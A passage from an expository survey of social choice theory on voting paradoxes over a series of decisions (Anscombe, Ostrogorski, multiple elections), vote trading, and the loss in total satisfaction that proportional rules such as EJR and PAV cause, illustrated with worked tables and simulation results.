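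Saunders replies with an example of eight decisions in which the same five people always oppose the same three. Under majority rule the five win every decision, for a total of 40 individual wins. Dividing the decisions in proportion to the size of each group produces 34, but everyone wins sometimes. He thinks this is better than giving some people everything and others nothing, though lottery voting makes a proportional division likely rather than certain.

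The reply fails when majorities shift. If the majority in the 60–40 example rotates round the circle, every voter wins 60 questions under majority rule. Under random ballot, each voter expects to win only 52, and chance also makes their records less equal. Saunders therefore sees a reason for lottery voting only where a persistent minority would otherwise have no say. Where majorities change from question to question, he thinks majority rule is both fair and likely to satisfy more people.

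## When most voters lose most of the questions

Most voters can lose most of the questions even when the majority changes on every question. Suppose five voters decide three yes/no questions by simple majority.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Questions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Voter 4 | no | no | no | 3 |
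| Voter 5 | no | no | no | 3 |
| Outcome | no, 3–2 | no, 3–2 | no, 3–2 | |

Voters 4 and 5 win all three questions, each time with a different ally. Voters 1, 2 and 3 are a majority of the group, yet each loses two of the three.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's 1976 paper *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* discusses such cases. Anscombe's paradox occurs when more than half the voters lose more than half the questions. It casts doubt on the idea that deciding each question by majority vote carries out the majority's will. Here the majority got its way on all three questions, but a proposal to reverse all three decisions at once would now pass by three votes to two.

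The gap between winners and losers can be much wider. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, describe a pattern of ballots that works for any number of questions, three or more. With 101 questions, a bloc of 100 voters always votes yes. Another 101 voters each vote yes on one question, different for each voter, and no on the other 100. Yes wins every question by 101 votes to 100, so the bloc wins all 101 questions and each of the other voters wins one. The losers outnumber the winners and agree with one another on almost every question, but on each question one of them sides with the bloc.

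### Choosing a party instead

Now suppose the five voters elect a party to decide all three questions. One party promises yes on every question and the other promises no, and each voter chooses the party they agree with on more questions. Voters 1, 2 and 3 choose the yes party, which wins by three votes to two. It then decides every question against the majority on that question.

This is Ostrogorski's paradox, named after Moisei Ostrogorski, who wrote about party politics in 1902. Fritsch (2022), in *The Price of Majority Support*, gives a larger example with nine voters and seven topics. A party that takes the majority's side on all seven loses, five votes to four, to a party that takes the minority's side on all seven. Fritsch sees such cases as a limit on populism, meaning a party always following majority opinion.

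Some writers use the name for a milder conflict, in which the winning party disagrees with the majority on most questions but not all. Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* gives an example with three voters choosing between a Mountain Party and a Plain Party. Voter 1 sides with the Mountain Party only on economic policy, voter 2 only on foreign policy, and voter 3 on both. All three side with the Plain Party on social policy. The Plain Party wins by two votes to one, although two voters prefer the Mountain Party's economic policy and two prefer its foreign policy.

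### A package nobody voted for

Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker study a different problem, the paradox of multiple elections. In their simplest example, three voters each vote yes on two of three questions, and each chooses a different pair. Yes wins every question by two votes to one, but nobody votes yes on all three.

Brams and colleagues mainly apply this to American elections, in which many people vote for a president, a senator and a representative on the same day. In 1988, voters elected a Republican president and a Democratic Senate and House, a combination abbreviated as RDD. Brams and colleagues show that this could happen without a single voter choosing that combination. The table gives their example with 13 voters, in which each RDD candidate wins by seven votes to six.

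| Ballot | Voters | Offices on which each of them gets their choice |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | 3 | 2 |
| RDR | 3 | 2 |
| RRD | 3 | 2 |
| DDR, DRD, RRR | 1 each | 1 |
| DRR | 1 | 0 |
| RDD | 0 | 3 |

None of the 13 voters gets all three of their choices, but nine get two. This paradox can therefore occur when most voters get most of their choices.

In November 1990, about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County voted on 28 statewide propositions. Counting only the county's votes, 11 propositions passed and 17 failed. Brams and colleagues found that no one had voted for that exact combination.

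This is less surprising than it sounds, since 28 yes/no questions allow about 268 million combinations, and most of them could not have appeared on any ballot. The most common ballots were abstaining on everything (1.75%) and voting no on everything (1.72%). Ballots matching the *Los Angeles Times* recommendations came fifth (0.29%), and yes on everything came ninth (0.20%). A rule that adopted the most common yes/no combination would have rejected all 28 propositions based on fewer than one ballot in 50.

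The result on three bond issues for environmental projects is more telling, because there were only eight possible combinations of yes and no votes. The first and third bonds passed and the second failed, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen. It ranked fifth, far behind yes on all three (26%) and no on all three (25%). Brams and colleagues call the outcome a hodgepodge, but voters who supported all three bonds got two of them, and those who opposed all three stopped one.

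Two votes in the House of Representatives in 1993 show the same effect. The House approved President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), but only 18% of members voted for both. Another 36% voted only for NAFTA, 32% only for the budget and 14% for neither. About two-thirds of members therefore won one vote and lost the other.

### How the paradoxes differ

Anscombe's paradox is about how often each voter wins, Ostrogorski's is about a conflict between voting on each question and voting for a party, and the paradox of multiple elections is about how many people voted for the whole winning package. The table compares four sets of ballots on three questions, with Y for yes and N for no. The party vote is again between an all-yes and an all-no party. The second and third sets come from Mbih and Valeu (2016), *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité*.

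| Ballots | Outcome | Most voters lose most questions | Winning party is on the losing side of most questions | Nobody voted for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYN, YNY, NYY, NNN, NNN | NNN | Yes | Yes | No |
| YYN, NNN, NYY, YNY, YNY | YNY | Yes | No | No |
| YNN, NYN, NNY, NYY, YYY | NYY | No | Yes | No |
| YYN, YNY, NYY | YYY | No | No | Yes |

The second row has the same ballots as the first, but with yes and no swapped on questions 1 and 3. Rewording a question this way doesn't change which voters win it, so Anscombe's paradox remains. But it changes the positions of an all-yes party, and Ostrogorski's paradox disappears. If the number of questions is odd and the majority gives the same answer to all of them, the two paradoxes always occur together, as in the first row.

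### What the tallies leave out

The outcome of each question depends only on the number of votes for and against. Very different sets of ballots can produce the same tallies. In each row of the next table, five voters reject each of three proposals by three votes to two.

| Who votes yes | Questions lost by voters 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Voters who lose most questions |
|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 on every question | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
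| Voters 1, 2 and 3, each on a different pair | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Voters 1 and 2 on question 1, voters 1 and 3 on question 2, voters 4 and 5 on question 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The voters lose six times in total in every row, but the losses are divided among them differently. The first row has a persistent minority, the second shows Anscombe's paradox, and in the third four of the five voters win most of the questions.

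Brams and colleagues give a similar explanation for the paradox of multiple elections, which is that counting each question separately does not distinguish voters who want the whole winning package from voters who want only parts of it. Suppose each ballot gives a package one point for every question on which the two agree and subtracts one for every question on which they disagree. Brams and colleagues prove that the package with the most points is always the one that wins question by question.

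In the first example, no on everything gets three points from each of voters 4 and 5 and loses one point for each of the other three, for a total of 3. Yes on everything gets −3. When the group counts question by question, two people who agree with a package completely can therefore outweigh three who narrowly disagree with it. But in a single vote between the two packages, each person counts once, and yes wins by three votes to two.

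This is Pivato's distinction between mean and median again. Choosing no rather than yes on everything changes the five voters' satisfaction by −1, −1, −1, 3 and 3, so the mean change is 0.6 and the median is −1. No package is then a Condorcet winner, because only the package chosen question by question could be one.

### The rule of three-quarters

Carl Wagner proved in 1983 that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side has, on average across the questions, at least three-quarters of the votes. His proof counts the same votes by question and by voter.

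1. The average share of voters on the winning side of a question equals the average share of questions that a voter wins.
2. If more than half the voters won less than half the questions each, and the rest won at most all of them, that average would be below ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

In the first example the average majority is only 60%, but the paradox can also occur with larger majorities. Suppose that 101 voters decide 101 questions, 50 of them win every question, and the other 51 win 50 questions each. If those wins are spread evenly, every question is decided by a majority of 75 or 76 votes (about 75%), yet 51 of the 101 voters lose most of the questions.

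A group can check Wagner's condition from the published tallies, without knowing who voted for what, but votes on controversial questions often won't meet it. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer list other conditions that rule out the paradox. One, by Laffond and Lainé, is that every two voters disagree on fewer than 41.4% of the questions.

Laffond and Lainé also found a condition that rules out a broader form of Ostrogorski's paradox, in which the majority package loses to some other package. The condition is that the questions, after rewording some if necessary, can be ordered so that each voter says yes either to the first few or to the last few. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give a fast way to check this from the ballots, but they show that random ballots almost never meet the condition when there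 are many voters and questions.

### Changing a few decisions

A group can also look for a package that most voters support, meaning one that gives each of them their way on more than half the questions. In the five-voter example, changing only the first decision to yes is enough. Voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 then win two questions each, but voter 3 wins none, and total satisfaction falls from 9 to 8.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that there is always a package that agrees with the majority on more than half the questions and has at least as many supporters as opponents. They also give a reasonably fast method for finding one. No stronger guarantee is possible, because the example with 201 voters requires changing 50 of the 101 decisions.

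Overruling the 50 majorities lowers total satisfaction by about half a percent, from 10,201 to 10,151, because each majority is only one vote. Members of the bloc go from 101 wins to 51, and the others go from one win to either 49 or 51.

Fritsch therefore measures the loss by the number of individual votes that match the outcome. In the example with nine voters and seven topics, the majority package matches 39 of the 63 votes. Changing two decisions reduces the matches to 37 but raises the number of voters who win most of the topics from four to eight. With three topics, there is always a package with majority support that has at least five-sixths of the greatest possible number of matches.

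### When some questions matter more

The results so far count every question equally. Baharav and colleagues also consider questions with different weights. When everyone uses the same weights, the guarantee still holds. Some package has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the majority on questions carrying more than half the total weight.

In the other version, each voter divides a total weight of 1 among the questions, and the side with more weight wins each question. This can make the conflict much worse. In a simplified version of one of their examples, nine voters decide two questions. Four want yes on the first and each give it a weight of 0.9. Five want no on the first and each give it 0.6. All nine want yes on the second.

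Yes wins the first question by 3.6 to 3.0 and the second without opposition. But the five lose the question that matters most to them, so they oppose the result. Any package that a majority supports must include a no on the first question, which carries 73% of the total weight. Baharav and colleagues show that in other examples this share can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

The weighted rule still does what Brighouse and Fleurbaey want from it here. If the weights measure real stakes, yes on both questions is worth 6.0 in total, compared with 5.4 for no on the first and yes on the second, and the majority that would overturn the result has less at stake than the minority that would keep it.

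Wagner's rule also holds for individual weights. The paradox cannot occur if, on average, at least three-quarters of the weight is on the winning side. The proof is the same, except that it adds up weights instead of counting questions. When everyone uses the same weights, a majority of at least three-quarters on every question ensures that the majority package doesn't lose to any other package. This follows from applying Wagner's rule to only the questions where the two packages differ.

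### How often this happens

Mbih and Valeu calculated how often the paradoxes occur in a simple model. Three yes/no questions allow eight ballots, and the model treats every way of dividing the voters among them as equally likely. In very large electorates, Anscombe's paradox occurs in about 3.1% of cases and Ostrogorski's in 17.2%. The second figure includes the milder version of Ostrogorski's paradox, in which the winning party is on the losing side of two of the three questions. Both paradoxes occur together in only 0.8% of cases, which are the cases where the party vote reverses every decision.

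For longer series, Mbih and Valeu used computer simulations. With 99 voters, they found Anscombe's paradox in the following share of cases.

| Number of questions | Anscombe's paradox |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 0.35% |
| 11 | 0.16% |

The paradox is much rarer with an even number of questions, because a voter can win exactly half of them. With four questions, its estimated frequency is about 0.001%. Ostrogorski's paradox becomes more common as questions are added, and Mbih and Valeu think its frequency approaches 27% or 28%.

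These figures come from a model, not real electorates. The model includes many cases with lopsided majorities, so a committee that votes only on divisive questions may face Anscombe's paradox more often than in the model. The Los Angeles figures show how many people voted for the winning package, but not how many voters lost most of the propositions.

### Should the group change the result?

The paradox can cause practical problems. Baharav and colleagues point out that an opponent of the result could call a final vote and reveal that most people are dissatisfied. Fritsch notes that a negotiated package without majority support will fail at ratification.

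But the five voters have good reasons to keep their three decisions. Reversing all of them would lower total satisfaction from 9 to 6, and a proposal to reverse any one of them would fail by three votes to two. The compromise that four voters support leaves voter 3 with no wins, whereas the original decisions give everyone at least one. Even PAV, which has the strongest proportionality guarantees of the rules Chandak and colleagues compared, keeps all three decisions, because they score 6.67 and the compromise scores 6.

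We should also expect the paradox when majorities shift over a short series. If five voters each toss a fair coin to decide their opinion on every question, each has an 11/16 chance of winning any one question but still has about a 23% chance of losing at least two of three. Over 101 questions, a voter's chance of losing most of them is practically zero.

The result in the example with 201 voters, where 101 people lose 100 questions out of 101, is harder to excuse. Chance does not produce such a record, and here PAV would depart from the majority's decisions by letting the bloc win only about half the questions. The 101 losers have much the same complaint as a persistent minority, even though they are the majority.

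## Whether the majority winner on each question still matters

A group that believes in majority rule can judge a series of decisions by two standards. The first is that the Condorcet winner, which on a yes/no question is the option with more votes, wins every question. The second is that no majority would exchange the whole package of decisions for another, which would make that package a Condorcet winner among packages. The five voters who rejected three proposals by three votes to two met only the first standard, because a majority of them would then have reversed all three decisions at once.

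### The only possible Condorcet winner

Kadane proved in *On Division of the Question* (1972) that if preferences are separable and every question is yes/no, only the majority package, which consists of the majority winner on each question, can be a Condorcet winner.

1. Any other package goes against the majority on at least one question.
2. Switch the decision on that question and leave the rest alone.
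3. Because preferences are separable, everyone who wanted the switched outcome prefers the new package, whatever the other decisions are.
4. These voters are a majority, so the original package loses to itself with one decision switched.

Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, trace the result to a 1967 paper by R. E. Park. It holds even if some voters care mostly about one question and others about another, but every voter counts equally in it, whatever their weight. In the earlier example with nine voters, four people with heavier weights outweighed the other five on the first question. The five share a favourite package and form a majority, so that package is the Condorcet winner and the one the weights select is not.

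Switching one decision at a time leads from any package to the majority package, and a majority supports each switch. So if the majority package loses to some rival, the majority votes form a cycle. Three of the five voters prefer yes on everything to no on everything. But a different majority of three would then switch each decision back to no, one at a time, until the group returned to no on everything. No package is therefore a Condorcet winner.

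### How the majority package can lose

Choosing the majority winner on every question can even leave all voters worse off. Kadane imagines three voters and three proposals, each of which taxes a different voter a dollar and gives thirty cents to each of the other two. Every proposal passes by two votes to one. Each voter pays a dollar and receives sixty cents, so all three would rather have rejected everything. Counting how many questions each voter won would not reveal the problem, because each won two out of three.

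With only two questions, the majority package can lose only to the package that reverses both decisions, since every other package differs from it on just one question. If voters care equally about both questions, it cannot lose to that package either. Wins outnumber losses across the two questions, and voters who win one and lose the other add equally to both counts, so more voters win both questions than lose both. The majority package can lose only when some voters care more about the question they lost.

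*The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting* (Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley, 2017) gives the probability that a Condorcet winner exists among the four possible packages of answers to two yes/no questions. The table shows its results for very large electorates next to the figures for four unrelated options.

| Model | Four packages, separable preferences | Any four options |
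|---|---|---|
| Each voter's ranking is drawn independently, all rankings equally likely | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Every way of dividing voters among the rankings is equally likely | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Separability therefore helps only a little. These are models of random opinions, and real opinions may produce cycles more or less often.

With many questions, it is hard to check whether the majority package is a Condorcet winner. Baharav and colleagues prove that this is co-NP-hard, as is checking JR, PJR or EJR. They see this as an advantage, because an opponent of the majority package would have trouble finding a package that beats it. That is less reassuring when such a package is obvious, as it is for the three taxpayers.

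### Trading votes

Legislators often agree to vote for each other's proposals, a practice called vote trading or logrolling. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that this lets voters express how much they care. Tullock also claimed that trading would lead a group to the Condorcet winner if there was one and would prevent cycles if there was not.

Kadane's result undermines the first claim. Casella and Macé point out that the only possible Condorcet winner is the package the group gets without trading, so a trade can only lead away from it or back to it. Schwartz (1977), in *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading*, reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. If no winning coalition prefers any other outcome to a given one, the group must choose that outcome when nobody trades, but trading can lead to a very different one.

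Several papers of the 1970s went further and argued that vote trading and majority cycles always go together. Schwartz denies this, and Miller, in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, attributes the disagreement to how many people benefit. If preferences are separable and the questions are yes/no, a majority can gain by agreeing on a package other than the majority winner on each question only if there is no Condorcet winner. But two voters can gain from a trade even when a Condorcet winner exists, because the others don't change their votes.

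In the following example, the numbers are what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes.

| Voter | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Without trading, both proposals pass by three votes to two. This package is a Condorcet winner, since voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer it to rejecting both. But voters 1 and 2 each prefer neither proposal to both. If voter 1 agrees to oppose A and voter 2 agrees to oppose B, both proposals fail. Each trader gains 1, but the group's total falls from 2 to 0.

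Voters 3 and 4 can undo the damage by agreeing to support both proposals. According to Casella and Macé, when there are only two questions or only three voters, vote trading always ends at the Condorcet winner if there is one. With more than two questions and more than three voters, it may end somewhere else.

Vote trades can also hurt the people who make them. Casella and Macé reproduce a 1973 example from William Riker and Steven Brams with three voters and six proposals.

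| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | −4 |

Without vote trading, all six proposals pass and each voter ends with 2. Voters 2 and 3 can agree to defeat proposals 1 and 2, so that each of them gains 2 and voter 1 loses 6. Each of the other two pairs can do the same with two of the remaining proposals. After all three trades, every proposal has failed and everyone has 0, because each voter gained 2 from each of their own two trades and lost 6 from the trade between the other two voters.

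All three would gain by agreeing to go back. Casella and Macé report that when groups of any size may trade, there is always a sequence of trades that ends at a package no group can improve on for all its members, but voters may not find that sequence. In a laboratory experiment they describe, nobody had a profitable trade left in more than two-thirds of the final distributions of votes, but many trades along the way involved votes that made no difference to the result.

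Selling votes for money creates other problems. Suppose a proposal is worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex and would cost Bob 30. At a price of 11, Bob wants to buy one vote, which is enough to defeat the proposal, and Alex is willing to sell. But once Alex sells, Ann's vote can no longer change the result, so she wants to sell too, leaving two sellers and one buyer. No other price balances supply and demand either. In a model where voters may choose at random between buying and selling, one person ends up with a majority of the votes, and in a large enough electorate voters do worse on average than under majority rule.

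Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading improves welfare only under strong assumptions and that schemes such as storable votes are more promising. Trading also cannot help a persistent minority, which has no winning votes to offer.

### The conflict with proportional shares

A proportional rule is designed to depart from the majority package. In the 60–40 example, it gives the larger bloc 60 wins and the smaller bloc 40. All 60 members of the larger bloc prefer the majority package, which gives them 100 wins, so the proportional package loses to it by 60 votes to 40. The majority package is a Condorcet winner here, so a rule that always picks a Condorcet winner must give the smaller bloc no wins.

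Since PJR and EJR both require 40 wins for the smaller bloc, no rule that satisfies either can always choose a Condorcet winner among packages. Weakening the standard of proportionality does not help much. Weak JR requires only that some member of the bloc win at least once, but even one win for the bloc's 40 voters produces a package that loses by 60 to 40. The same conflict arises with three voters and three questions if two voters always outvote the third.

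The two standards are compatible on some sets of ballots. When the majority rotates around the circle of 100 voters, the majority package gives everyone 60 wins. It also satisfies EJR, because only a group of more than 60 voters who agree on something could claim more than 60 questions, and no such group exists.

No rival package can beat the majority package either. The 40 losers on each question sit side by side, so two voters who sit directly opposite each other never lose the same question. Suppose a rival package switches some of the decisions. A voter prefers it only if they lost more than half of the switched questions. The voter sitting opposite then lost fewer than half of them and prefers the majority package, so the rival's supporters cannot outnumber its opponents. A group with shifting majorities like these can have both majority decisions and proportional shares, while a group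 with fixed blocs has to choose between them.

### Reasons to keep the majority's decision

Under question-by-question majority, a town can justify each decision separately. It can say that it closed a road because most voters wanted it closed. Under a proportional rule, it may have to explain that most voters opposed the closure but had already won the votes on the library and the swimming pool. Someone who lives on the road and has never used either may not find this a good reason.

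The majority's decisions are also harder to overturn. Robert's Rules of Order, a widely used American manual of meeting procedure, lets a single member require that a motion be divided if it contains independent resolutions on different subjects. Kadane shows that if the chair automatically divides every amendment in this way, the majority package survives every proposed change, and no other package does. A proportional package in the 60–40 example would face 40 separate motions to reverse the minority's wins, and each would pass.

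Under Robert's Rules, this protection applies only if a member asks for the division. The three taxpayers would all support an amendment that rejected their three proposals together, so none of them would have a reason to divide it.

Kadane also offers some evidence that package votes can defeat proposals that majorities might support separately. Between 1967 and 1969, nine American states held votes on revisions to their constitutions. Five states put the whole revision to voters as a single package, and all five failed. The other four divided their revisions into 37 parts, and 35 passed. Kadane attributes this to a few fierce opponents of each provision, who together could defeat a package but not the separate parts. Nine states are too few to prove this, and because they chose their own procedures, the five rejected revisions may simply have been less popular. But the pattern is a reason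 to doubt that a vote on a whole package is always a better guide to what the majority wants.

Deciding each question by majority requires no record of past votes. A proportional rule depends on how often each person has won, so someone must link each person's ballots over time, which makes a secret vote harder to organize. Majority rule also gives the highest total satisfaction when everyone has the same stake in every question.

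Pivato adds that an option that a large majority opposes may not be politically feasible, however good it is for the group as a whole. The same applies to a voting rule. If a simple majority can change the rule, the 60 can abolish proportional shares whenever they like. A group that wants to keep proportional shares has to make the rule harder to change, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote.

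### Reasons to give it up

The 40 people in the minority have a good reply to the objection that the proportional package lost 60–40. They complain that the same 60 people decide everything, and the vote between packages is one more question that those 60 decide. Its result adds no new argument, because it shows only that the majority would prefer to win more often, which was already clear.

The argument from stability has a similar weakness. The majority package is stable in this example because the 60 have no reason to compromise, which is what the 40 object to. Stability matters for a group that would otherwise reopen its decisions every month, but a group can also achieve stability by agreeing not to reopen them.

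Decisions that are each defensible can also add up to a bad package, as they did for the three taxpayers. Casella and Macé describe the reverse problem, in which majority rule blocks projects that together would benefit everyone. Suppose five neighbourhoods each want a project worth 10 to them, and each project would cost each of the other four neighbourhoods 2. Every project fails by four votes to one, but if the town built all five, each neighbourhood would gain 10 and lose 8.

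These examples are reasons to consider the decisions together, but they do not support proportional shares in particular, since a unanimous agreement would solve both problems. The case for proportional shares depends on persistent minorities. Without them, the case for keeping the majority's decisions is stronger, because overruling a majority helps no group that usually loses.

### Keeping it for some questions

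A group could reserve majority rule for grave questions and divide the rest proportionally. Suppose 10 of the 100 questions are grave and the bloc of 60 wins all of them. If the group applies proportional shares only to the other 90, the smaller bloc wins 36. If its 10 losses also count towards its claim, it wins 40 of the 90, the same number it would win if all 100 questions were divided proportionally.

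The difficulty is deciding which questions are grave. If a majority decides this as questions arise, the 60 can call every question grave. Allowing any single member to demand a majority vote, by analogy with Robert's Rules, would have the same result. So the group would need to list the grave questions in advance or let the minority veto additions to the list. The minority may also care most about the grave questions, in which case this compromise lets it win only on the questions that matter less to it.

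Robert's Rules suggests another dividing line, between related and unrelated subjects. A group could keep a separate account for each subject, so that wins on parks never offset losses on schools. But claims are rounded down, which matters more in small accounts. If the 100 questions fell into 50 subjects with two questions each, the bloc of 40 would have a claim of 0.8 on each subject, which rounds down to zero and guarantees it nothing.

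The group could instead follow the majority by default and depart from it only when a bloc falls behind its claim. In the 60–40 example, the larger bloc wins the first two questions. The smaller bloc wins the third, because by then it has a claim to one win (3 × 0.4 = 1.2, rounded down). It also wins the fifth, and the pattern repeats every five questions, so it ends with 40 wins.

The default can cause a problem when there are more than two options. If blocs of 34, 33 and 33 each want something different, the default gives the largest bloc the first three questions. On the fourth, both other blocs have a claim to win, but only one can. Sequential Phragmén avoids this by giving each bloc one of the first three questions.

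A simple default also overrules majorities that would have shifted anyway. When the majority rotates round the circle, voters 63 to 100 lose the first three questions. Their 38% share gives them a claim to one win by then (3 × 0.38 = 1.14), and nobody can yet know that they will soon start winning, so the default overrules the majority almost exactly as it does with the fixed bloc.

This problem is smaller if the rule overrules the majority only after a group has fallen a few wins behind. Under majority rule, no group in the rotating series is ever more than four wins short of its claim. A rule that allowed a shortfall of five would never overrule a majority in that series, and the fixed bloc of 40 would still win at least 35 questions.

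## What proportional outcomes cost in total satisfaction

Whenever a proportional rule overrules a majority, more people lose the question than win it. In the 60–40 example, each member of the larger bloc wins 40 fewer questions under proportional shares than under majority rule, and each member of the smaller bloc wins 40 more. The larger bloc loses 2,400 individual wins in total and the smaller bloc gains 1,600, so average satisfaction falls from 60 questions to 52.

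### Where the loss comes from

The loss on each question is the gap in approvals between the most popular option and the one that wins. In the 60–40 example, the gap is 20 on each of the 40 questions where the majority is overruled, so the total loss is 800. The total is smaller if the most popular option wins more often or if the gaps are narrower.

The number of questions on which a proportional rule has to overrule the majority depends on how often the blocs disagree. Suppose the blocs of 60 and 40 disagree on only some of the 100 questions. The table gives the average satisfaction under majority rule, the EJR package with the highest total satisfaction, and PAV.

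| Questions on which the blocs disagree | Majority rule | Best EJR package | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 52 | 52 |
| 80 | 68 | 64 | 62.4 |
| 60 | 76 | 76 | 72.8 |
| 40 | 84 | 84 | 83.2 |
| 20 | 92 | 92 | 92 |

Under EJR, unanimous questions count as wins for the smaller bloc. If the blocs disagree on 60 questions, the smaller bloc already wins the other 40, which is all that EJR guarantees it, so EJR doesn't require any change. PAV gives up more total satisfaction because it favors outcomes that keep the two blocs' wins in a ratio of three to two.

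Proportional outcomes reduce total satisfaction less when some voters accept both blocs' options. Suppose the blocs disagree on everything, except that 15 members of the larger bloc would also accept the smaller bloc's option. That option then has 55 approvals against 60, and giving the smaller bloc its 40 wins lowers the average only from 60 to 58. If everyone accepts an option, choosing it does not lower total satisfaction, because no other option can have more approvals.

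Close votes have the same effect. Suppose that on 40 of the 100 questions, nine members of the larger bloc side with the smaller one, a different nine each time, so that these votes split 51–49. If the smaller bloc wins exactly those 40 questions, the average falls from 56.4 to 55.6. But a rule can be sure of picking out those 40 questions only if all the ballots are available before any question is decided.

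### The worst case

Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, asks how large the loss can become. For a given set of ballots, he divides the highest total satisfaction of any package by the highest total of any package that satisfies a proportionality axiom. The price of the axiom is the largest this ratio can be for a given number of voters and questions. A price of 1 means that some package satisfying the axiom always achieves the highest total satisfaction. Teh assumes that every voter approves at least one option on every question and, for most of his results, that there are at least as many questions as voters.

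With two completely opposed blocs, the ratio peaks at about 1.21, when the larger bloc has about 71% of the voters. It can be much higher when there are many small groups. Suppose 10 of 100 voters always approve the same option, and each of the other 90 always approves an option that nobody else approves. Choosing the option with the most approvals satisfies 10% of the voters every time. The table shows how much lower the average is with the best proportional packages.

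| Number of questions | Most approvals | Best JR package | Best PJR or EJR package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 200 | 10% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9.9% | 1.9% |

However long the series is, JR requires only one win for each of the 90 isolated voters, so the group of ten can win all but 90 of the questions. PJR and EJR entitle each isolated voter to one question in every hundred, so the group of ten never wins more than a tenth of the questions.

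Teh proves that with *n* voters and *T* questions, the price of JR is at most *T*/(*T* − *n* + 2√*n* − 1). For 100 voters, this is about 5.3 with 100 questions and 1.09 with 1,000, the same as in the example, so no ballots can give a higher price. The proof sets aside *n* questions to give every voter a win and chooses the option with the most approvals on the rest.

For PJR, EJR and EJR+, the price can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of voters, *n*, even when there are several times as many questions as voters. Teh also proves that the price never exceeds *n*, because each question can satisfy at most *n* voters and a proportional package can always satisfy at least one voter per question. With 100 voters, the price of EJR could therefore be anywhere between 5.3 and 100.

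We can learn little about a typical group from these bounds. The example requires 91 different options on every question, so it doesn't apply to a town council voting yes or no. The loss is large because almost nobody agrees with anybody else.

### The cost of finding the best package

Finding the package with the highest total satisfaction is easy, and finding one that satisfies EJR is reasonably quick. But Teh proves that finding the package with the highest total among those that meet a proportionality condition is NP-hard, whether the condition is JR, PJR, EJR or EJR+. This is true even if each voter casts the same ballot on every question and no option has more than four supporters. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method can guarantee a total arbitrarily close to the highest such total.

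The problem is easier when voters fall into a few types whose members always vote alike. For JR, the running time then grows steeply only with the number of types, and for EJR it also depends on the size of the largest claim. Three coalition parties whose members vote as blocs count as three types, however many members they have. If ballots never change and there are only a few options, we only need to decide how many times each option should win.

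### Simulated voters

Worst cases can be rare, so researchers have also simulated groups of voters. In his 2020 paper *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner placed 20 voters on a two-dimensional map, 14 of them around one point and 6 around another. They made 20 decisions, each with five new options placed at random on the map. Each voter approved the closest option and any other option no more than 1.5 times as far away. Lackner repeated this 10,000 times.

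His first measure was how often voters had at least as many wins as their quota, rounded down. He did not measure average satisfaction. A voter's quota is the running target that Perpetual Quota uses, based on how many people share the voter's opinions. No rule can always meet everyone's quota, even rounded down. If eight voters cast the eight possible ballots on three yes/no questions, each has a quota of 1.5, but one of them must lose all three.

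The second measure was how equally the voters shared influence. A voter's influence increases with each win by 1 divided by the number of people who approve the winning option, so a win shared with many others counts for less. In the 60–40 example, majority rule gives each of the 60 an influence of 100/60, or about 1.67, and each of the 40 none. Under proportional shares, everyone has an influence of 1.

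Approval voting, which picks the option with the most approvals each time, did badly on both measures. So did a lottery that lets voters narrow down the options in random order, and Perpetual Equality, which gives a voter with one win fewer than the others more weight than all the others combined. Lackner blames the lottery's result on the short series and thinks lotteries don't suit such cases. Perpetual Quota was among the best on both measures, and it performed best with most of the other kinds of groups he tried.

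In these simulations, everybody votes every time. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) reports that rules of this kind become less fair and meet fewer quotas when some voters are absent.

Chandak and colleagues used a similar map and did measure satisfaction, as the share of questions a voter wins. They compared the rules on average satisfaction, the 25th percentile and the Gini coefficient. The 25th percentile is the satisfaction of the voter a quarter of the way up from the least satisfied. They preferred it to the lowest satisfaction, which was often zero. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 when everyone is equally satisfied and rises towards 1 as satisfaction is concentrated in fewer people. The table shows these figures for three ways of dividing the 100 questions between the blocs of 60 and 40.

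| Wins for the 60 and the 40 | Average | 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 60% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 60 and 40 | 52% | 40% | 0.09 |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In one setting, 20 voters decided 50 questions with 20 options each. A third of the voters were clustered in one part of the map and two-thirds in another. The next table gives the averages over 1,000 trials. Under round robin, voters take turns choosing.

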